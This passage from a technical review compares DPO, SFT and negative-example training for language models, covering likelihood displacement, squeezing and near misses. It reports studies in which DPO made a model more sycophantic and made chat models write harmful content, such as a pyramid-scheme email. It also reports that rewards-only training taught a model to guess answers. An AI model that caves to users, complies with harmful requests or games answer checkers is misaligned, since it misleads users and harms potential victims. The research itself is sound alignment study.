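The improvement can be tiny, and it depends on stopping in time. If the errors of all three classifiers are unrelated, the best point along the line gives this student an accuracy of 80.2 per cent. Moving further lowers its accuracy, which eventually approaches 57 per cent, below that of either teacher. The student does better when the teachers share errors, because shared errors cancel in the difference. This may be a reason to take both teachers from the same family of models.

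### DPO and SFT on the same chosen responses

Later comparisons support both methods, depending on the data. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the weak-over-weaker test with mathematical reasoning. SFT on solutions from a 7B model made a stronger 8B model worse. DPO that preferred those solutions over a 3B model's improved the 8B model about as much as DPO on verified solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model.

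It is less clear what the model learned from these pairs. In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues used the correctness of the final answer to decide which solution in each pair was preferred. Training raised the model's score from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0, even when the pairs preferred wrong answers to right ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the useful signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. But since opposite labels both helped, some of the gain may have nothing to do with the direction of the pairs, unlike in Geng and colleagues' experiments.

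*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) found the reverse for models that fill a gap in the middle of a program. SFT on the chosen completions alone matched and sometimes beat the best contrastive method, while DPO on the same pairs collapsed. The paper cautions that its data had been selected for difficult negatives. Bad completions therefore helped determine which examples the SFT model saw, even though it never trained on them. The task also requires the model to stop exactly where the gap ends. A demonstration shows the right place to stop, but DPO can favour any completion that differs from the rejected one, including one that runs on too long.

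Model size may matter too. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on school mathematics problems.

| Model size (parameters) | Before | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.6% | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 31.2% | 54.4% | 49.1% |
| 3 billion | 10.7% | 18.4% | 14.4% |
| 7 billion | 75.8% | 76.4% | 83.9% |

The low scores at 3 billion parameters mostly reflect answers in the wrong format. SFT used the dataset's reference solutions, whereas DPO used pairs of the model's own attempts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. The result at 7 billion would fit Geng and colleagues' finding that demonstrations stop helping once the model is about as good as the demonstrations. On harder competition problems, the methods Li compared at 1.5 billion parameters differed by only about half a point.

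Preference pairs seem better suited to open-ended tasks. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Index SLM Technical Report* that adding DPO after SFT improved a small chat model's writing and its answers to open questions but left its knowledge and reasoning about the same. Their explanation is that a writing prompt has no single best response, so a standard of relative quality is more useful than one text to imitate.

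Some developers use both methods on one dataset. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, found that DPO did worst on pairs whose responses had similar quality scores. They used DPO for the pairs with a clear difference and SFT on the chosen response for the rest. With Llama-3-8B, the combination raised the length-adjusted win rate on one conversation test from 9.4 per cent with DPO alone to 14.4 per cent, but lowered the win rate on another test from 20.4 to 16.6 per cent.

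### What open recipes adopted, and what came with it

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of openly documented models, treats preference training as a way to gain abilities beyond what SFT can provide. The models' developers paired responses that no longer helped the model with even worse ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference data for the 7B chat model has 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. Another 125,000 pairs come from a pool of 23 models with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and 10,000 more are multi-turn conversations.

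Blank and colleagues found that this stage also made the model more sycophantic. They asked factual questions that the model answered correctly, then had the user object. The model switched to a wrong answer 12 per cent of the time before DPO and 32 per cent afterwards. The data contained no visible cause. A user corrected a fact in only 11 conversations, and none showed the model wrongly giving in.

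The increase in false acceptance came from the difference between the two teachers, since Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Training only on their pairs produced a rate of 35 per cent, and reversing the labels reduced it to 0.6 per cent. SFT on the chosen responses caused less than half as large an increase as DPO. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between their rates accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in the trained models. A direction defined by "the larger model's response is better" therefore includes every other difference between the two models, and some of those differences make false acceptance more likely.

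Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, explain how irrelevant features get in. If the chosen responses contain some feature with probability a and the rejected ones with probability b, a classifier that looks only at this feature can identify the chosen response with accuracy

1/2 + |a − b|/2.

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80 per cent of its responses and the smaller one in 30 per cent, bullet points alone identify the chosen response 75 per cent of the time. Adding more pairs from the same two models does not reduce this figure. On school mathematics problems, a classifier given only formatting, not length, perfectly separated the responses of one pair of models.

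Curci and colleagues also found that such pairs trained models less well than Geng and colleagues had reported. The original preference data for a small OLMo 2 model, which used many generators and a judge, raised its average score by 4.8 points, while data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 points on average. The two studies trained different models and mostly used different generators, so it is unclear which difference explains the results. Drawing responses from nine models without a judge improved the average result for three of the four models tested, but the results were still well below those from the judged data. With many generators, the chosen response does not always show the same model's habits, so a difference in quality makes up more of what the pairs have in common.

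## Where the probability goes when a bad response is pushed down

DPO can make even the chosen response less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement. Probability then moves to responses outside the pair, and nothing in the pair shows whether those responses are acceptable.

Suppose DPO trains on "A preferred to C" in the blue sky example. A falls from 0.30 to 0.20, and C falls from 0.30 to 0.02. A is now ten times as likely as C, so the loss is much lower. The other three responses gain 0.38 between them. The DPO loss is the same whether B or D gains all of it, but validity rises from 0.50 to 0.78 if B does and falls to 0.40 if D does.

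In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) observed displacement when they trained a small Qwen model for 100 passes over 1 per cent of UltraFeedback. The chosen and rejected responses both lost probability, so other responses must have gained it.

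### How preferring "No" to "Never" can produce "Yes"

If logits could move independently, the chosen response's probability would never fall. A DPO step would raise only that response's logit, so its term in the softmax would grow by a larger factor than the sum of all the terms. Displacement must therefore come from something that different responses share.

A language model turns the prompt and any preceding tokens into a list of numbers h, called the hidden embedding. Each token z in the vocabulary has its own list, W_z, and its logit is the inner product W_z·h. When the chosen and rejected responses are single tokens, c and r, DPO moves h in the direction W_c − W_r. Because every token's logit depends on the same h, this changes the logit of each token z in proportion to W_z·(W_c − W_r), even if z appears in neither response.

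In a simplified example, the vocabulary has three tokens and each vector has two numbers. The first runs from disagreement to agreement, and the second measures emphasis. "No" is the preferred response and "Never" the rejected one, so training moves h in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never", which is (2, −2). The table shows the effect of moving h by an eighth of that difference while the token vectors stay fixed.

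| Token | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (−4, 0) | −1 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Never (rejected) | (−6, 2) | −2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Yes | (4, 0) | +1 | 0.15 | 0.58 |

As intended, training made "No" about 43 times as likely as "Never", up from 16 times. But "Never" expresses stronger disagreement than "No", so the direction from "Never" to "No" points partly towards agreement, and "Yes" gains the most probability.

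Razin and colleagues derive the general rule for a single pair of tokens. At any moment, the log-probability of the chosen token changes in proportion to

m − (1 − p_c + p_r) W_c·W_r − Σ_z p_z W_z·(W_c − W_r),

where the sum covers every token outside the pair and

m = (1 − p_c)‖W_c‖² + p_r‖W_r‖² + (1 − p_c + p_r)‖h‖².

The term m is never negative and raises the chosen token's probability. The second term lowers it when the chosen and rejected tokens have similar vectors. The third lowers it when the vectors of other likely tokens point in the direction of training. In the example, the three terms sum to 5.85 − 6.0 − 1.2 = −1.35, so the probability of "No" starts to fall even if the token vectors can change. If h is frozen, only the part of m with ‖h‖² remains, and the chosen token's probability can't fall.

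Razin and colleagues found this geometry in real models. In Gemma-2B, a small Google model, the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" measured only 0.16 along the vector for "No" and 3.14 at right angles to it. Training on the pair therefore pushed the model mostly in a direction unrelated to "No".

They then trained three models on prompts that asked whether the model would make a given statement. Each model got one round of SFT on one-word answers, then 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over runs with different prompts.

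| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | None notable |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | None notable |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None notable |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

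When the chosen and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went mostly to other spellings of the chosen word, such as lowercase "yes". When the two tokens were similar, tokens with a different meaning gained probability.

These falls are measured between any two steps of training, so they include temporary dips. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average by step 5, but by step 25 nearly all the probability was on other spellings of "no". In Gemma-2B, "No" ended up far more likely than at the start. The experiment shows that a pair can push a model towards the opposite answer, but not that the model stays there. The effect was also weaker in OLMo-1B without SFT, where "No" lost only 0.13 and "Yes" did not gain.

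### Measuring similarity in longer responses

In longer responses, each position has its own hidden embedding. Let H_c be the sum of these embeddings over the chosen response and H_r the sum over the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

H_c·H_r − ‖H_c‖².

A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly, which should make the chosen one's probability fall further. The paper's exact result weights each pair of positions separately, and the score simplifies this by setting all the weights to one.

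To test it, they trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the loss. A and C differ only in the order of two colours, but this alone doesn't show that training on them would cause displacement, because the score depends on how the particular model represents the two responses.

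A pair also tends to score high if the rejected response is the longer of the two, because hidden embeddings in current models nearly always point in broadly similar directions. Razin and colleagues therefore divided by length when they used the score to select data.

### Refusal training that produced compliance

In their most serious example, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse more harmful requests, though both already refused most of them. They had each model write two responses to every unsafe prompt in a test set called SORRY-Bench. They always ranked a refusal above a non-refusal and used a reward model to break ties. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses were refusals. When asked for an email to recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme, for example, a model declined both times and offered other help in almost the same words.

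DPO on these pairs cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. The rates also fell on prompts outside the training data. When asked again for the pyramid scheme email, Llama wrote one that invited the women to join an "exclusive healthcare community".

No pair ranked compliance above refusal. Some pairs contained two compliant responses, which could have taught compliance directly, but refusal rates also fell when the models trained only on pairs of refusals. In those pairs, even the rejected response was acceptable. Making it less likely also made the refusal the developer preferred less likely, and harmful answers became more likely.

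Razin and colleagues compared three ways to prevent this. The first added an SFT term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. The second kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, or about 18 of 370. The third replaced the data with response pairs from various other models, where each pair had one refusal and one non-refusal, labelled by people.

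| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

With filtering, the chosen refusals still lost a lot of probability, yet the models refused more often, so other refusals must have gained much of that probability. The SFT term made the chosen refusals more likely but raised the overall refusal rate less than filtering did. A drop in the chosen response's probability is therefore not a reliable sign of harm, and developers also need to check what the model says instead. The experiment used only unsafe prompts, so it does not show whether filtering also made the models refuse harmless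 requests.

### Pushing down what was already unlikely

Ren and Sutherland explain differently where the probability goes. Gradient ascent raises each other candidate's logit in proportion to that candidate's probability, so a dominant response gets most of the increase. Suppose the model in the sky example has come to favour C, and one step of size 1 pushes down E, the gibberish.

| | Before | After |
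|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 0.100 | 0.056 |
| B (good, never shown) | 0.060 | 0.032 |
| C (near miss) | 0.800 | 0.895 |
| D (plainly bad) | 0.030 | 0.016 |
| E (gibberish) | 0.010 | 0.002 |

E's probability could fall by at most 0.01, but C's rose by 0.095, almost all of it taken from A, B and D. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the model's probabilities are already concentrated and the rejected response is unlikely. An unlikelihood penalty would barely change any of the probabilities here.

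Their experiments with DPO showed the same pattern. The chosen response, the rejected response and rewordings of both all lost probability. To find where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland looked at the model's most likely token at each position, given the preceding words of the chosen response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, a larger rise than SFT had produced for its demonstrations. But these tokens need not form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability may be why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training.

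Razin and colleagues object that squeezing cannot by itself explain why the chosen response becomes less likely. In the simple model that Ren and Sutherland analyse, the upward push on the chosen response cancels the effect. If the pair were "A preferred to E", the logits of B, C and D would not change and A would become more likely.

However, in a long response the upward and downward pushes directly cancel only while the two texts are identical. After the first difference, the model predicts the rejected response's tokens in contexts that never occur in the chosen response, so nothing there directly offsets the downward push. Squeezing can happen in those contexts, and shared weights can spread its effects. The two explanations therefore seem compatible. Similar embeddings explain how a chosen response can lose probability even when it is a single token, while squeezing explains why the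 outputs that were already most likely gain probability when a rejected response is unlikely.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) also finds the squeezing effect in models that process images and text, and attributes it to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the chosen ones. DPO gives such pairs less weight, but often does not reduce it enough. *SPS* (2026) describes the same concentration of probability in reinforcement learning, where it limits how widely a model explores other solutions. But *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) argues that the effect of one update may not persist through training, because negative examples interact with positive ones as the model changes.

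### What each remedy fixes

Adding an SFT term is the most direct way to stop the chosen response's probability from falling, but its weight α is hard to set. The total upward push on the chosen response is βw + α, where w is the DPO weight that shrinks during training. With the common settings of β = 0.1 and α = 1, the SFT part is at least ten times as large as the DPO part and eventually makes up almost all of the push. In Cho and colleagues' test on the small Qwen model, this combination drove the chosen responses towards a probability of one and moved the model far from its starting point. As SFT usually does, the added term also lowers the probability of good answers that no example shows, such as B.

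DPO-Positive, which Arka Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, intervenes only when the chosen response falls below its starting probability. It subtracts a penalty from the gap inside the DPO loss:

λ max(0, −r_c),

where r_c is the implicit reward of the chosen response and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This creates a soft floor, since pushing the rejected response down further can still make up for the penalty. Cho and colleagues tested it on an artificial task with four responses per prompt, only two of which appeared in a pair. DPO-Positive kept the chosen response from falling but sometimes barely raised it, while some responses outside the pair gained.

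Their own method, Bounded-DPO, limits how much the loss can fall through the rejected response. Where DPO uses the rejected response's current probability, Bounded-DPO uses the mixture

λp(y_r) + (1 − λ)p_ref(y_r),

where λ is now between 0 and 1. Even if p(y_r) drops to zero, the mixture stays at or above (1 − λ)p_ref(y_r). For the loss to stay below its starting value, the ratio of p(y_c) to the mixture must not fall below its starting value either. For a single pair, this gives

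p(y_c) ≥ (1 − λ)p_ref(y_c).

With λ at 0.5, A's probability could not fall below 0.15 in the sky example, which still leaves up to 0.85 for other responses during training. The method also has a clear end point, where the chosen response has all the probability. For a single pair, SFT on A has the same end point, where B has none.

Cho and colleagues compared the methods on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and on school mathematics problems.

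| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | Mathematics, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded-DPO ranked first on both tests, but its gains over DPO are under three points, and each figure comes from a single run. Neither test measures how many different acceptable answers a model still gives.

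Fresh on-policy pairs address squeezing, because a response the model has just written rarely has a low probability under that model, but they do not prevent displacement between similar responses. The pairs that undid Llama's refusals came from Llama itself, and a model that usually refuses will mostly produce pairs of refusals. The human-labelled pairs came from other models and worked better because the responses in each pair differed in whether they refused.

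Ren and Sutherland suggest running SFT on both responses in each pair before DPO, which makes the rejected responses more likely. This made the model slightly worse at first, but after four passes of DPO it beat the ordinary procedure in 69 per cent of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60 per cent of those judged by Claude. They argue that many rejected responses are reasonable answers, so imitating them widens the range of good responses, though this argument would not hold for harmful ones.

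Researchers also disagree about whether to discard pairs of similar responses. MixDPO, the method in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, keeps them for SFT on the chosen response. It did better than both DPO-Positive and DPO with an SFT term in a test with Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also keeps such pairs, but uses them as comparison signals rather than to directly widen the gap between the two responses.

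Other work changes the DPO objective itself. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for replacements for the KL penalty that keep training stable and avoid displacement. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces displacement to the lack of normalisation in DPO's implicit reward, which means the loss doesn't fully account for responses outside the pair. It also finds that displacement is concentrated on a few outlier tokens, and proposes an added term that mainly corrects low-probability tokens. This concentration may help explain why DPO often improves a model's answers even as the chosen responses become less likely.

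Training on a negative example can remove one response without determining what replaces it. How much this matters depends partly on how many responses are acceptable. Razin and colleagues point out that earlier studies found DPO made models worse at mathematics, where few responses are correct and almost any shift in probability away from them does harm. A request for a story has many more acceptable responses that could gain probability, but the refusal experiment shows that it may still go to unacceptable ones.

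## Which bad examples teach most: near misses and the model's own mistakes

A model learns most from bad examples that differ from good ones in a single respect, or that it would often have produced itself. Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. In those settings, training on bad examples alone can greatly improve a model, but mainly by bringing out knowledge it already had.

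### One difference at a time

The computer scientist Patrick Winston introduced the near miss in his 1970 thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 15*, recorded in 2010, he explains it with a program that learns what an arch is. After the program has learned that two blocks must support a third, the teacher presents the same structure with the two supports touching and says that it is not an arch. Touching is the only difference, so the program adds a rule that the supports must not touch.

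With more differences, the program could not identify which one mattered. If a bad example differs from a good one in k respects, and any combination of them could make it bad, there are 2ᵏ − 1 possible explanations. One difference gives one explanation, and five give 31. In the blue sky example, C differs from A only in the order of the colours, so labelling C "wrong" identifies the order as the mistake. The same label on D, "Someone painted it", could mean that the answer is too short, mentions a person or leaves out the air.

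Winston's program relied on a teacher who chose each example based on what the program had learned so far. *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* describes a later system that finds its own near misses by searching for negative examples that resemble a positive one. For language models, multiple-choice tests are a convenient source of near misses because their writers deliberately make the wrong options plausible.

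### Subtracting a model of wrong answers

Hamdan and Yuret used such options to measure how much a model learns from negative examples. Their method, Likra, fine-tunes two copies of a base model, one on questions with right answers and the other on questions with wrong answers. Both copies learn by ordinary SFT, so no training step pushes any answer down. The negative examples only count when Likra scores an answer a to a question q:

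score = log p₊(a | q) − log p₋(a | q),

where p₊ is the probability from the copy trained on right answers and p₋ the probability from the other copy. By Bayes' rule, the ratio p₊/p₋ is proportional to the odds that the answer is right, provided each copy has learned its kind of answer accurately.

Suppose the first copy gives "table salt" a log-probability of −0.50 per character and "salt water" −0.45, so it wrongly picks salt water as the compound. If the second copy gives them −0.55 and −0.35, subtracting its values from the first copy's gives scores of +0.05 for table salt and −0.10 for salt water, so table salt now ranks higher.

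The main experiment used Mistral-7B, a base model with seven billion parameters, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. In the other test, HellaSwag, the model has to pick the right ending to a short description.

| Model | Test | Untrained | SFT on right answers | Likra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Challenge | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B | HellaSwag | 83.2% | 84.7% | 96.3% |
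| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | ARC-Challenge | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 73.1% | 72.5% | 90.7% |

Accuracy on ARC-Challenge jumped by nearly 15 points when the number of wrong answers rose from 64 to 128, which took only eight more updates. Doubling the number of right answers added less than one point on average. Likra worked about as well when Hamdan and Yuret replaced the first copy with the base model without fine-tuning, so that all the fine-tuning data were wrong answers.

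Among the wrong answers, near misses from the same question gave the best results, followed by answers to other science questions and then text from an unrelated test. Even the unrelated text brought accuracy to about 70 per cent, above SFT alone.

Hamdan and Yuret also tracked how each copy's probabilities changed on test questions. SFT on right answers made right answers more likely and irrelevant ones less likely, but it barely lowered the probability of the most likely wrong option. The copy trained on wrong answers made wrong options much more likely and right ones less likely, so it could tell right from wrong options on new questions even though it had never seen a right answer in fine-tuning.

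### How much of the gain comes from the scoring

Some of Likra's improvement may come from compensating for a poor test method. Hamdan and Yuret had the model score each option separately, without seeing the others. In *In Case You Missed It*, Borchmann (2024) found that the same Mistral model scored 54.1 per cent on ARC-Challenge when it saw one option at a time and 74.6 per cent when it saw them all, with no training in either case. Borchmann estimates that 31 per cent of the questions are hard to answer without the other options. In one, the model must pick the item with the greatest mass, and "puppy" is right only if the other options are lighter.

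Scoring options separately also favours answers that are common phrases. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, point out that an answer can lose probability to other wordings of itself, as "computer" does to "PC". They corrected for this by comparing each option's probability given the question with its general probability in that kind of task. The correction needed no training and improved accuracy for every GPT-2 and GPT-3 model they tested.

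Likra's subtraction has the same form. If both copies give "salt water" a high probability partly because it is a familiar phrase, that part cancels. The result with unrelated text supports this reading, since using random endings from another test beat SFT by about four points even though they contain no information about mistakes in science. Cancellation probably isn't the whole explanation, because near misses added another eleven points. On HellaSwag, the second copy may also have learned to recognise machine-written text, because a language model wrote that test's wrong endings.

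Hamdan and Yuret doubt that a few hundred wrong answers could teach a model much science. They conclude that the base model already had the knowledge, but that the probability it gave to other plausible answers hid it. Borchmann's figure of 74.6 per cent supports this conclusion. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that near misses help extract what a model knows, but weaker evidence that they would change what it writes.

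Likra can't easily generate text, because its ratio works for choosing among four sensible options but not among all possible text. Suppose the first copy gives gibberish a probability of 0.01 and the second gives it 0.0001. The ratio is 100, so the gibberish scores higher than a good answer with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, whose ratio is 6. Hamdan and Yuret suggest using Likra to check answers instead. Training a single model on close pairs does change what it writes, but if the model represents the two answers in a pair too similarly, the training can also make the chosen answer less likely.

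### Mistakes the model actually makes

On-policy samples contain each mistake about as often as the model makes it. In the blue sky example, a hundred samples would include about 30 copies of C, 15 of D and 5 of E, so training on the bad samples would concentrate on C, which accounts for most of the false acceptance. If C became rare, training on new samples would shift to D, which a fixed list of bad answers would not allow.

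*Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) has a model write descriptions of flaws for particular mathematical solutions, then trains it to move away from them. Average scores rose by 2.3 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 7.5 for one with 4 billion and 6.0 for one with 8 billion. The paper attributes the larger gains to bigger models writing better descriptions.

A small sample of a model's responses will usually miss its rare mistakes. If a model gives a disastrous response once in 10,000 attempts, eight samples have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of including one. Someone has to search for such responses or write them by hand.

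### Rewarding right answers or penalising wrong ones

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to each problem and a program checks the final answers. Standard training rewards the right solutions and penalises the wrong ones. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) separated the two by training some models only with rewards for right solutions and others only with penalties for wrong ones.

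Suppose a solution contains a token to which the model gave probability p. If the solution is right, the logits at that position change in proportion to

+p(1 − p) for the sampled token and −p·pⱼ for every other token j.

If it is wrong, the signs are reversed:

−p(1 − p) for the sampled token and +p·pⱼ for every other token j.

In both cases, the probability of a token that was already almost certain hardly changes. This protects grammar and routine steps, which appear in both wrong and right solutions. As with unlikelihood training, what replaces a penalised token depends largely on the pretraining prior.

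These formulas equal the changes from SFT and gradient ascent multiplied by p. The loss that Zhu and colleagues used in training divides by the token's probability at the time of sampling. This cancels the factor p, so one rewarded sample initially acts like a step of SFT and one penalised sample like a step of gradient ascent. The table shows the effect of such steps, with size 1, on whole responses in the blue sky example.

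| | Before | Model writes A, reward | Model writes C, penalty | Average over all samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| B (good) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| C (near miss) | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| D (plainly bad) | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| E (gibberish) | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Validity | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Diversity | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

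The last column is the same for rewards alone and penalties alone. The probabilities of right and wrong answers add up to one, so raising the total probability of right answers is the same as lowering the total probability of wrong ones. With unlimited fresh samples, the two methods would give identical updates. Both would make B more likely, because the model sometimes writes B and the checker approves it.

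Real training uses only a few samples per problem, which makes rewards and penalties work differently. Suppose A and B are both right answers. If the model happens to write A, a reward makes A more likely and B less likely, so the next sample is more likely to be A again. Repeated rewards can eliminate B by chance. Penalties for wrong answers don't favour either A or B. They also stop once every sample for a problem is right, whereas rewards continue to favour whichever right answers come up.

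### What penalties alone achieved

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on 7,500 problems with eight attempts at each. They measured Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Pass@1 shows how often a single attempt is right, and Pass@256 shows whether the model can still produce a right answer in 256 attempts. PPO and GRPO are standard training methods that use both right and wrong solutions. MATH and AIME 2025 are sets of competition problems.

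| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Rewards alone | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Penalties alone | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Penalties with rewards at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

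On MATH, training with penalties alone came within a point of the full methods on the first attempt, and the model could still solve as many problems as before training. Rewards alone also improved the first attempt, but with 256 attempts the model solved fewer problems than before training. That loss is a form of false rejection, since the model no longer produced correct solutions it could once find. Entropy on held-out problems fell quickly with rewards and stayed near its starting level with penalties. The AIME figures are less certain because the test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

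The contrast was greater with Qwen3-4B, which can reason at length before answering, though Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with that mode switched off. Penalties alone raised its Pass@1 on MATH to 94.0 per cent, close to the 94.5 per cent it scores with the mode switched on, while rewards alone brought no improvement. As in the science test, the model already had the ability, and penalties brought it out by suppressing the model's usual way of answering.

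*From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) found a similar split with a method that updates the probability of a solution without showing the model the question. Training with only rewards led to collapse, while 20 steps of training with only penalties made the model reconsider its reasoning about 6.5 times as often.

Zhu and colleagues also report that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of training steps with penalties alone. Adding rewards at a tenth of the penalties' weight prevented this. They tested mainly Qwen models, whose pretraining makes them unusually good at mathematics.

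### When either half alone does harm

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on three models and a different set of problems.

| Model | Rewards alone | Penalties alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improved, but less than with both | Improved, but less than with both |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, a general base model | Learned to guess answers without reasoning | No steady progress, then garbled text |
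| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, already fine-tuned to reason | Reasoning got worse | Reasoning got worse |

Both failures are consistent with how the training works. A program that checks only the final answer also rewards lucky guesses, which are shorter than proofs. Repeated penalties shift probability away from likely tokens, and some of it goes to tokens that don't belong, which is how gradient ascent produced gibberish in unlearning.

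The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to. On the one model they share, penalties alone helped in both. Tang and colleagues trained for 300 steps, long enough for the decline that Zhu and colleagues had seen to appear. They also made more updates on each batch of samples, so the samples had more time to go out of date. Penalties alone still did better than rewards alone on new problems, even where both did worse than the combination. But the results rule out the general claim that a model can learn to reason from its mistakes alone. Training on mistakes alone seems to work for a limited time on models that already favour good solutions.

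Tang and colleagues got the best results when they gave right solutions half the weight of wrong ones, compared with a tenth for Zhu and colleagues. They also found that penalising tokens the model had confidently chosen in wrong solutions kept its output varied. Penalising tokens that were already unlikely made the output more concentrated, which is the same squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland described for DPO. When Tang and colleagues removed the extra weight on confident mistakes from their method, Qwen3-8B-Base's average on three mathematics tests fell from 53.2 to 50.8 per cent.

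### The case for teaching by prohibition

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (via negativa is Latin for "the negative way"), builds a general argument on results like those of Zhu and colleagues. Cheng argues that which response is better depends on who is asking, what they know and how they weigh accuracy against brevity or tone. No finite set of comparisons can capture all this, so a model learns substitutes such as agreeing with the user. By contrast, people can check a response for faults one at a time, such as a false statement or instructions for making malware.

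Cheng borrows the logic from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a single counterexample refutes a general claim but no number of confirming cases proves it. Each prohibition permanently rules out some responses. Cheng argues that after enough prohibitions, the remaining responses are approximately acceptable, and that pretraining is good enough for the model to produce them. He concludes that developers should teach safety, factual accuracy and consistency through prohibitions, and use preferences only for qualities such as helpfulness, creativity and tone.

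The argument is right that negative evidence can settle what positive evidence leaves open. Gold's learner could never discover from good examples alone that its guess was too large. But repeatedly narrowing the set of permitted behaviours may not produce the right set. A model that answers every question with "I can't help with that" breaks none of the prohibitions in Cheng's examples, and banning unhelpful answers would bring back all the difficulties of defining helpfulness. Some prohibitions are also easy to state but hard to check. For example, applying "Do not contradict established facts" to C requires knowing the physics.

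Prohibitions are also different from negative examples. Cheng's template for future methods is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. Training on the revised answers is training on good examples, even if every principle is a ban. The advice data from Kutasov and colleagues worked in much the same way.

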